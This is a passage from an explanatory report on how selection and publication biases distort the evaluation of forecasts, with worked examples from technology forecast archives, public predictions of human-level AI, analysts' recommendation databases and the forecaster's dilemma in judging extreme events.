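Which figure to use depends on the question. A reader who picks a forecast from this archive without looking at who wrote it should expect it to come true 45 percent of the time. A company that hires one of these ten people at random should expect 57 percent of that person's forecasts to come true. A researcher who reports only the first figure as the accuracy of experts has mostly measured the columnist's accuracy. The weakness of the per-expert figure is that someone who made a single forecast, and so scores either 0 or 100 percent, counts as much as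 someone who made a hundred.

The columnist also makes the sample smaller than it looks. If some people are simply better forecasters than others, what matters is how many people the sample represents, and how evenly. A standard way to estimate this is to square the total number of forecasts and divide by the sum of the squares of each expert's number:

200² / (100² + 20² + 8 × 10²) = 40,000 / 11,200 ≈ 3.6

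The pooled hit rate is roughly as informative about experts in general as a hit rate from fewer than four people who each made the same number of forecasts.

Grading fewer of the columnist's forecasts would save work. Say the researcher grades all 100 forecasts by the other nine experts, and a random 20 of the columnist's 100. If 6 of those 20 came true, her raw hit rate is 66 out of 120, or 55 percent, which is too high because the columnist now makes up only a sixth of the sample. She can correct this by weighting each forecast by one divided by its chance of inclusion:

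estimated hit rate = Σ(oᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Here oᵢ is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not, and πᵢ is the chance that it entered the sample. Each of the columnist's forecasts had a 1 in 5 chance, so it counts five times, and the others count once. The result is (6 × 5 + 60)/(20 × 5 + 100) = 90/200, or 45 percent, the same as for the whole archive.

The same correction works for the magazine. A forecast from a New Year issue with ten forecasts should count ten times as much as one that was alone in its issue. The correction also works for reprints. If news agencies sent one forecast to thirty newspapers, someone who draws newspaper articles at random is about thirty times as likely to find it as a forecast that appeared once, so she should divide its weight by thirty. Bold forecasts probably get reprinted more than cautious ones, so without the correction the sample would make the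 experts seem more reckless than they were.

Weighting works only if the researcher knows each forecast's chance of inclusion, which she doesn't for a collection of forecasts she happened to come across. It also can't make up for forecasts that had no chance of inclusion, such as those by an expert whom no newspaper quoted.

Wise's results can also be averaged in more than one way. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that Wise sorted his predictions into 18 areas of technology, with hit rates from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for new materials. The median was 45 percent, and half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 percent. This median counts every area equally, regardless of how many predictions it has. Housing had only 22 predictions and new materials only 18, and in groups that small a few lucky or unlucky cases can change the hit rate a lot, so we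 shouldn't conclude that new materials were four times as predictable as housing.

### Logging what drops out, and publishing the rest

Every study loses some forecasts, and a record of how many and why lets readers judge how much the losses affect the results. Carie Mullins's 2012 Tauri Group report for the US Department of Defense is a good model. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team reviewed 300 documents from universities, companies, governments and other public sources and extracted 2,279 forecasts, of which 2,092 were precise enough to assess. The team established what had happened for 1,055 of them, using 2,016 other documents.

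The first cut removed only 8 percent of the forecasts, but the second removed half of the rest. If 40 percent of the 1,055 checked forecasts (422) had come true, the hit rate for all 2,092 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if every unchecked forecast failed, to 70 percent, if they all came true. The true rate is unlikely to be near either end, but there is reason to expect more failures among the unchecked forecasts, because a satellite launch leaves plenty of records, while confirming that something never happened can take a long search. Without the log, a reader would see a sample of 1,055 and not know how many forecasts had been left out.

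*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the team's earlier, smaller study of about 300 forecasts. It tests nine attributes of the forecasts, including the type of technology and the type of publication, and finds that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Numerical methods were the most accurate, as in the 2012 report, but expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point, though not necessarily near the forecast date.

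The exclusions complicate this comparison of methods. Extending a data series automatically produces a number and a date, so most such forecasts are specific enough to be included. Experts often speak more loosely, and only their most precise statements are kept. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues compared may therefore be typical of numerical forecasting but not of what experts usually say.

The effect of time horizon depends just as much on the sample. Kott and Perconti report that, in Fye and colleagues' data, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14 percent at longer ones. Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers. But in 2018 the same team applied the same rule for success to documents that Muehlhauser had picked partly for their careful reasoning, and 37 percent of the technology forecasts, all with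 horizons of ten years or more, succeeded. The two sets differ in other ways, such as the very long horizons included in the 2018 set, but the choice of documents probably explains much of the gap.

Readers who see only a hit rate have to trust every choice the researcher made, so the last step is to publish the data. With the 2012 report, Mullins included spreadsheets that list every source, every forecast and how the team graded it. Such files let outsiders find mistakes, as Muehlhauser did with the 2018 study, and regrade the forecasts under different rules. They also spare others the work of starting again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggests that another collection of about a thousand old technology forecasts would be useful for comparison.

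### Archives that change

A researcher should also save her own dated copy of the material, because the archive may change. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a commercial database that records which shares analysts at brokerage firms advised clients to buy or sell. Researchers test these recommendations as they would forecasts, by checking how the shares performed afterwards, although a recommendation usually doesn't specify how far the price will move or by when.

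The copies date from between 2000 and 2007, and each goes back to 1993. Any two copies should therefore be identical for the years they share, but 1.6 to 21.7 percent of the records differed from one copy to the next. In the worst case, 97,582 of the 450,225 records in the 2004 copy had changed in the next one, including 92,244 that had disappeared.

Deletions were the most common change, with 131,413 across all the copies. Another 74,214 records appeared in a later copy but should have been in the earlier one if they were genuine. In 23,838 cases the analyst's name was missing, which removes the recommendation from that person's record. In 15,828 the advice had changed, for example from "buy" to "hold".

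The changes followed a pattern, so they could bias the results as well as make them less precise. Bold recommendations, those at least one step from the average of other analysts on a five-step scale, were overrepresented among the changed records in every copy. These recommendations affect an analyst's reputation the most.

Ljungqvist and colleagues then ran standard tests of analysts' skill on each copy. The copies from 2001 to 2005 exaggerated how consistently the same analysts picked good shares, compared with a corrected version from 2007. But when analysts upgraded a share, its average price rise over three days was smaller in the 2004 copy (2.30 percent) than in the 2007 copy (3.02 percent). The tests mostly pointed in the same direction on every copy, so the changes affected the size of the estimates more than the overall conclusions.

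Thomson Financial, which owned the database, attributed the changes to data-handling mistakes. It had also altered some old ratings because brokers had adopted new rating scales and asked it to convert them. Even if nobody was trying to hide bad advice, such changes can mislead a researcher who doesn't know about them. She can detect them only by comparing copies of the database from different dates.

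After later changes to the same database, some users feared that the numbers identifying analysts had been shuffled in 30.7 percent of forecasts, which would put one person's forecasts in another's record. According to *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)* (2023), the figure was 2.87 percent. Samples of American companies were mostly intact, but those from other countries needed more care.

### What searching finds and misses

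Searchable archives of newspapers and books make it much easier to build a good sampling frame. A researcher can find forecasts by forgotten people in local newspapers, which collections of famous quotations leave out. She can also count how often each forecast was reprinted and use the count to estimate the weight it needs.

Search terms can bias the sample. A search for "predict" or "forecast" misses the many forecasters who just write that something will happen. Modern names are worse because they bring in knowledge of the outcome. A search for "internet" misses the 1964 forecast of a central data store with wide access, since nobody used the word in that sense yet. It finds only later writers, for whom the forecast was easier. Researchers can avoid this by choosing words that people used at the time, or by searching only for dates, such as "by 1980".

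A researcher can measure what her search misses by reading a random set of issues in full. If she finds 40 forecasts by hand and the search found 24 of them, the search catches about 60 percent of forecasts. She should then compare the 16 it missed with the 24 it found. If the missed ones came true much more or less often, the search is biased as well as incomplete.

Searches also miss forecasts when text-recognition software, which turns scanned pages into searchable words, misreads the text. Suppose the software reads 95 percent of words correctly and its errors are independent. It will then read a three-word phrase correctly 0.95³, or 86 percent, of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, which is plausible for a badly printed old newspaper, that falls to 51 percent. Searches will therefore tend to find a smaller share of older forecasts, and a researcher might conclude that forecasting became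 more common when in fact the printing had improved.

Some archive material no longer exists. The BBC wiped many of its television recordings in the 1960s and 1970s to reuse the tape, and the programmes that survive are not a random selection. Published listings help in part, because they name programmes whether or not a recording survives. A researcher can use them as her sampling frame and report how many of the programmes she drew are lost.

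Deleted posts on social media are a more serious problem, because the forecaster may be the one deleting them. If someone posts 100 forecasts, of which 50 come true, and then deletes 30 of the failures, the remaining posts have a hit rate of 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. Because these forecasts are missing precisely because they failed, no weighting can correct the rate unless someone knows how many posts there once were. The best protection is to collect forecasts while their outcomes are still unknown. According to ibiblio, Elon University and the Pew Center did something close to this with a database of predictions about the internet, which they started much earlier in the technology's life than Pool had with the telephone.

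## Who speaks up: public predictions of human-level AI

Even if nobody has removed anything from an archive, it lacks the forecasts that people held but never published. If those differ from the published ones, the archive has publication bias. Forecasts of human-level AI, meaning machines that can do roughly whatever people can do, are useful for studying this bias. One collection of them is public, other researchers have checked and corrected it, and similar people have answered the same question in several surveys. We can therefore compare people who volunteered a date with people who gave one when asked.

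### Why early dates get into print

In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the research group AI Impacts gives several reasons why early predicted dates for human-level AI reach the public more often than late ones. People tend to state a belief when they think others don't share it, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print that book.

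People who collect forecasts add their own bias. "AI by 2030" looks like a prediction, while "no AI before 2080" looks like a dismissal of one, so a collector is more likely to record the first. Suppose someone asks a hundred researchers whether human-level AI will exist by 2030, and twenty say yes. A collector who records only the yeses will have twenty forecasts for 2030 and no record of the eighty people who disagreed. Something like this happened with Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. The collectors recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor, who bet against it.

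A careful collector can avoid that mistake, but not a subtler version of it. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. The median date among all ten is around 2050, but the median among the five who mention human-level AI is in the 2020s.

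### The 95 dates behind a 2012 paper

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, including philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

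Requiring a date removed some of the strongest sceptics. In *AI timeline predictions*, his first write-up of the data, Armstrong notes that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to call AI impossible. Those claims had no date, so they were excluded. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", which counts as a date. The data therefore exaggerate how much predicted timelines lengthened.

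Armstrong reduced each of the 95 statements to a single year, which he called its median. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a survey he took the answer of the median expert. If someone forecast only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, and he decided which from the context.

Decisions about how to turn a statement into a median date could shift a forecast by decades. If someone said in 2000 that AI would arrive within forty years, the median is 2040 if forty years is read as the predicted date, and 2020 if it is read as the end of a range. On the second reading, every forecast of "within forty years" has a median 20 years ahead, and every forecast of "within fifty years" has one 25 years ahead. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the statements both with and without his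 medians and encouraged readers to work out their own. He also disclosed that one of the 95 statements was his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed.

The paper's main finding was that experts forecast no differently from anyone else. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 percent). Expert predictions also differed from each other, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested and rejected the idea that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

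They also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern as the rest, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes. This is a weak reason to doubt recent forecasts, because if people in every decade say "in about twenty years", those in one decade will eventually be right.

### What the corrections changed

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts later went through the data entry by entry, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. The group removed survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, duplicates, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It also removed entries that weren't about general AI, and some that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. These included several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members apparently had to choose between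 "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer had gone into the data. AI Impacts also added some predictions that the collectors had missed.

The cuts barely changed the overall results. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the average moved from 2040 to 2046, mostly because a few extreme forecasts have a large effect on an average.

AI Impacts also read the statements in a new way that kept "not before" forecasts. It looked for a year by which the speaker thought AI less likely than not to exist, and a year by which the speaker thought it more likely than not. "Not by 2080" gives 2080 for the first and nothing for the second, while "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The median was 2033 for the first and 2037 for the second. The second median is probably too late, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist by 3000 is recorded as 3000, though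 she may well expect it centuries earlier.

In 2016, Grace reported a more serious problem in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The spreadsheet has no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It has eight columns for how people arrived at their predictions, and one of these is "expert authority". That label seems to cover both experts who relied on their own unexplained judgement and non-experts who relied on experts. It applies to 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

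Their comparison had therefore mixed experts with non-experts. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others each appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classified as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who in 1970 attributed to Marvin Minsky a forecast that Minsky disputed, was classified as an expert. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously misclassified, so the errors may not explain all of the similarity between the groups. But she thought they were serious enough that the finding shouldn't count for much.

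Armstrong then sorted the edited data again, this time by what people did for a living. He separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI, from other AI researchers:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
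| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although every group except "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But the samples are very small. The first two rows correspond to about 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers. If both groups were equally inclined to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Among predictions made since 2000, the medians differ in the same direction, at 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

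### People who were asked

Publication bias should be much weaker in surveys. Taking part costs little, answers are usually anonymous, and people decide whether to take part before they have seen most of the questions. Someone with a dull opinion is therefore nearly as likely to be counted as someone with a striking one. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with the public statements of similar people in its dataset:

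| Survey | Who answered | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
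| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Across the four comparisons, the survey dates are later by an average of just under ten years. AI Impacts describes the gap as roughly a decade in one place and as less than a decade in another, and stresses that the comparison is rough.

The comparison is even rougher than the average suggests. Two of the three ranges span about thirty years, so almost any survey result would have fallen inside them. The Kruel interviews are in both sets of data, so the first two rows partly compare the interviews with themselves. The largest difference, +23, depends on a median of 2062 for "others", a group with very few members. AI Impacts also reports a median of 2101 for "others" since 2000 alone, which would make the difference −16. The other three differences average about five years.

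One flaw works in the opposite direction and may make the gap in the table too small. The survey dates are often the year by which a person gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving, while the dates from public statements may be later years than that, which happened to be mentioned. Overall, the data suggest a modest bias towards early dates in public statements, but they aren't enough to establish its size.

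Armstrong and Sotala had also found later dates in surveys than in public statements. But all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the statements came from recent decades, so AI Impacts thought the comparison revealed little about either surveys or statements.

### Entering the field and speaking up

Surveying everyone in a field removes the bias from who chooses to speak, but not the bias from who chose to enter the field. AI Impacts argues that people who already expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. In that case, even a survey that every AI researcher answered would give earlier dates for human-level AI than a survey of equally well-informed people in other careers.

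The Kruel interviews help separate the two effects because everyone in them was answering questions. The median prediction was 2062 for AI researchers and 2031 for AGI researchers. This 31-year gap is much wider than any plausible difference between statements and surveys, and a greater willingness to speak in public can't explain it.

The difference may not be a bias, because AGI researchers may know more about how close AGI is. AI Impacts could not rule this out, so it treats the gaps between groups as upper limits on the effect of selection. It estimated a gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and of several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Later events, unlike surveys, can show whether the AGI researchers were biased or better informed.

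Both effects shape any collection of public statements. In the edited data, AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, far more than their share of the AI field, so the overall median leans towards their view. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists these two effects as the only plausible substantial biases in AI forecasts that AI Impacts knows of.

### What newer surveys show

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach people who wouldn't normally volunteer a view. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, describing the subject only vaguely and offering $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so most were not campaigning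 for a particular date.

On average, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave 2116. The questions mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap, which is several times larger than the gap between surveys and public statements. A researcher comparing surveys with public statements should therefore first check that the questions match. The survey year also matters, since a similar survey in 2022 gave 2060 for every task.

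People who volunteer still give earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, most recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, who forecast developments in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The researchers in Grace's survey, about a year before, had given a date 17 years later, though progress in between may explain some of the difference.

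*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. The panel's definition of AGI covers only mainly non-physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, yet the panel's dates are much later than the volunteers'.

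The volunteers were not reckless, however. Their median forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were mostly close, and they underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. In this group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the next twelve months about as well as those who expected it later.

### How the milestones turned out

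Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of human-level AI, but some forecasts of narrower achievements can now be checked. In 2016 Grace and others asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good school essay or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) judged that about nine should have happened by February 2023 if the researchers were right, and that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than they would have got by always answering 50 percent. The score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

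Researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than they predicted and none that came later. Their median date for a computer good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, though Alexander judged that one had been good enough since 2019.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If they had simply kept the same distance, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, but the median shift was three. This is a milder form of the pattern Armstrong and Sotala saw in public statements. It appeared among people who had not volunteered their predictions, so publication bias can't be the whole reason for it.

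Forecasts about mathematics were also much too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave an 8.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that several AI systems had perfect scores a year later.

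Forecasts about AI in research mathematics have changed greatly and still differ widely. According to Alexander, researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top journals by 2066, while those in 2022 gave the date as 2037. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave only a 30 percent chance.

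Publication bias makes public forecasts earlier than those of similar people who stay silent, but not necessarily too early. If the silent people's forecasts are twenty years too late, the public ones may be closer to the truth.

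## Judging experts by events that happened and by famous mistakes

Publication bias depends on what forecasters expect, so it arises before anyone knows who was right. Selection on the outcome arises afterwards, when people choose forecasts or forecasters to study because of how things turned out. For example, after a crash or a failed product, people search the archive to find out who predicted it and who didn't.

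Studying only successes is common outside forecasting too. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), they told him they hadn't, "because we're interested in success". But if the failed companies followed the same practices, those practices can't explain why the others succeeded. Similarly, someone who studies only the people who foresaw a crash misses those who forecast crashes that didn't come.

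### How memory changes the odds

People who mostly remember experts' mistakes will think experts are worse than they are. If experts are right 60 percent of the time, and people are five times as likely to remember a mistake as a correct forecast, only about 23 percent of the forecasts people remember will be correct.

To find out how accurate the experts will seem, we can use odds, the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of wrong ones:

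remembered odds of being right = true odds × (chance that a correct forecast is remembered ÷ chance that a wrong one is)

In the example the true odds are 60/40 = 1.5, and the remembered odds are 1.5 × 1/5 = 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 1.3 turns the odds back into a hit rate of 23 percent. The bias can just as easily run the other way:

| True hit rate | Apparent hit rate if mistakes are five times as memorable | Apparent hit rate if successes are five times as memorable |
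|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 68% |
| 60% | 23% | 88% |
| 90% | 64% | 98% |

Which forecasts get remembered depends on who is remembering them. On the Freakonomics podcast, the economist Steven Levitt points out that people who made a wild forecast that came true have every reason to remind others of it, while nobody gains much from bringing up their failures. His mother forecast a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in fifteen years and talked a lot about those two. Her hit rate was about 13 percent, but a friend who was ten times as likely to hear about a hit as a miss would have put it at about 61 percent. Critics of experts have the opposite motive and collect the mistakes.

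The formula also helps a reader decide how much a collection of anecdotes should change her mind. Suppose an article lists three successful forecasts and twelve failed ones, which gives odds of success of 1 to 4. A reader who thinks experts are right about half the time can keep that view if she believes the writer was four times as likely to include a failure as a success. That is plausible for an article titled "Why experts are always wrong" but not for a random sample. She can seldom measure this ratio, so she usually can't calculate the true hit rate from the article.

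For simplicity, the formula treats all correct forecasts as equally memorable, but people mostly remember those that were also startling.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Disasters prompt the same kind of selection, because people check the forecasts only afterwards. In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. In 2012, after a trial over their failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2015 Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists and upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. Hardly anyone checks what seismologists said about the many tremors that were not followed by a major earthquake.

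In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) use this case to introduce a general problem. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a forecaster must choose between stating what she believes and looking competent.

They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a forecaster can know in advance, and noise, which nobody can. The outcomes average zero and have a variance of 1, of which the signal accounts for one third and the noise for two thirds. Three forecasters each state a single number before every outcome. The perfect forecaster states the signal. The second, whom we can call the cautious forecaster, ignores the signal and always says zero. The extremist knows the signal and deliberately adds 2.5 to it. The table gives the average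 size of their errors, on all outcomes and then on only those above 1.64, which are the highest 5 percent:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | the signal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Cautious | always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | the signal + 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but on the highest outcomes he is more accurate than a forecaster who makes the best possible use of what can be known. This is because very high outcomes are mostly due to luck. The highest 5 percent average about 2.06, and the signal accounts for only a third of that, about 0.69. The forecaster who makes the best use of the signal is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist predicts about 3.19, which is only 1.1 too high.

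Lerch and colleagues found that the effect disappears when the signal is strong enough. If noise made up only a tenth of the variance, the perfect forecaster would be about 0.2 too low on the highest outcomes, and the extremist about 2.3 too high. By squared error, the extremist wins once noise exceeds about 61 percent of the variance. The dilemma is therefore worst where events are hardest to foresee, and Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and earthquakes as examples.

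They also found it in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model, which let its estimates drift over time, was the most accurate on both. But when they counted only the tenth of quarters with the worst growth, or the tenth with the highest inflation, it was less accurate than the simplest of the four. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. Since a forecaster knows more about the current quarter than about next year, this result must come from how the quarters were selected.

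### Grouping by forecast instead of by outcome

The rain forecasters from the beginning of the report illustrate the problem. Ben said 60 percent on 40 days, of which 24 were wet, and 10 percent on 60 days, of which 6 were wet. A critic who looks only at the 30 wet days finds that Ben gave rain an average chance of 50 percent, and gives him a Brier score of 0.29. Another forecaster, Dora, says 100 percent every day. She scores a perfect 0 on the wet days, but over all hundred days she scores 0.70, against Ben's 0.15.

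Grouping the days by forecast reveals Dora's overconfidence. It rained on 30 of the 100 days when she was certain of rain, and on 24 of the 40 days when Ben gave it a 60 percent chance. This grouping is unbiased because Ben made each forecast before he knew whether it would rain, so the 60 percent group contains wet and dry days in their natural proportions. If the critic looks only at wet days, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the chance of rain.

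Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same point with supermarket sales. An item with any chance of selling has expected sales above zero, so the forecast for every item that sold nothing on a given day was too high, however good the forecaster. Tichy advises grouping items by their forecast instead, for example by checking whether all the items with forecast sales of about ten sold ten on average.

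For a study of archives, this means collecting every recession forecast and checking how many came true, as well as starting from the recessions and looking for forecasts. The economist Nouriel Roubini joked that stock and bond markets had predicted "10 out of the last three recessions" (Fortune, 2024). If that were literally true, a study that started only from the recessions would find that the markets had predicted all three, but it would miss the seven false warnings.

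### Scores that give extra weight to extremes

People have good reason to care more about forecasts of disasters than about forecasts of ordinary years, but a grader who gives disaster years more weight rewards forecasters for overstating the risk. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crash is 5 percent, and the grader multiplies the Brier score by ten in years with a crash. The forecaster gets her best expected score by stating 34 percent. If the grader ignores calm years entirely, her best forecast is 100 percent.

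A weighted scoring rule avoids this by putting the weight on levels of the outcome instead of on cases. The one that Lerch and colleagues use most is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the outcome and F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be z or lower. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or lower and 0 if it wasn't. The squared gap between F(z) and this term is therefore the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or lower?", and the integral adds up these scores over all levels z. The weight w(z) can be 1 for levels above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. A forecaster who always expects disaster scores badly in every calm year, because she gave a high probability to levels the outcome never reached.

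When Lerch and colleagues applied the rule to their simulation, with weight only on levels above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the cautious one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. However, they report that the weighted rules were not consistently better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasters. If the sample contains no extreme event, the weighted rules favour whoever thought one least likely. The rules also need a full set of probabilities, and Lerch and colleagues know of no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, which are what archives mostly contain. A researcher with old newspapers will usually have to count all the cases and group them by forecast.

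The forecaster's dilemma affects researchers as well as journalists. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking weather, and concluded that the AI models underestimated records. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object that evaluating only cases where a record fell favours models that forecast records more often. They turned each model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, scored them on all cases with a weighted rule, and found that two AI models were the most informative in most settings.

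*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for 2022 that each give a range of possible temperatures. The best AI model's Brier score for record heat three days ahead was 24 percent better than that of the physics-based forecasts. The paper also tests a statistically corrected version of the physics-based forecasts. Between 9 and 16 percent of actual records were hotter than anything in its range, about as few as for the best AI model. But it achieved this partly by forecasting records too often, as only 72 records occurred for every 100 its forecasts implied. Someone who checked the forecasts only when records occurred would have missed that fault.

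### When a correct call counts against the forecaster

If forecasters who exaggerate do well on extreme events, then success on those events may be a sign of exaggeration. Denrell and Fang (2010) derive this from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* and compare it with two laboratory experiments and a set of real forecasts.

The real forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal, which asked about 50 economists every six months to forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment. Christina Fang told Freakonomics that she and Denrell examined seven consecutive surveys and found that the economists who had correctly forecast extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. *Forecasting Charlatans* (2011) quotes the study's finding that the economist with the most accurate extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

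One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. According to Warwick Business School, he credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer in California who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom forecast one. A forecaster who overreacts to a single striking piece of evidence, such as expensive jeans, will forecast them often and will sometimes be right. Suppose a crash happens in one year out of twenty, and 80 of 100 forecasters are careful. They warn before 10 percent of crashes and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of calm years. The other 20 are reckless, and warn before 60 percent of crashes and in half of calm years.

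When a crash comes, 8 careful and 12 reckless forecasters can say they foresaw it. The reckless make up a fifth of the profession but three fifths of those who were right. If two crashes come and each forecaster's calls are independent, about 90 percent of those who called both will be reckless. This fits Denrell's remark, quoted by Warwick Business School, that even two successful bold forecasts are more likely to be a fluke.

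Reckless forecasters' warnings are also much less useful. When a careful forecaster warns of a crash, one follows about 34 percent of the time. For a reckless forecaster the figure is 6 percent, barely above the overall crash rate of 5 percent. If a company can protect itself for a tenth of what a crash would cost it, it should act on a warning when the chance of a crash is above 10 percent. It should therefore listen to the careful forecaster and ignore the reckless one.

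This argument is about averages, so a brilliant forecaster could still be among the twenty people who called the crash. Even if she foresaw 60 percent of crashes and rarely raised a false alarm, on the day after a crash she would look the same as a reckless forecaster who had also called it. The only way to tell them apart is to look at what they said in the calm years.

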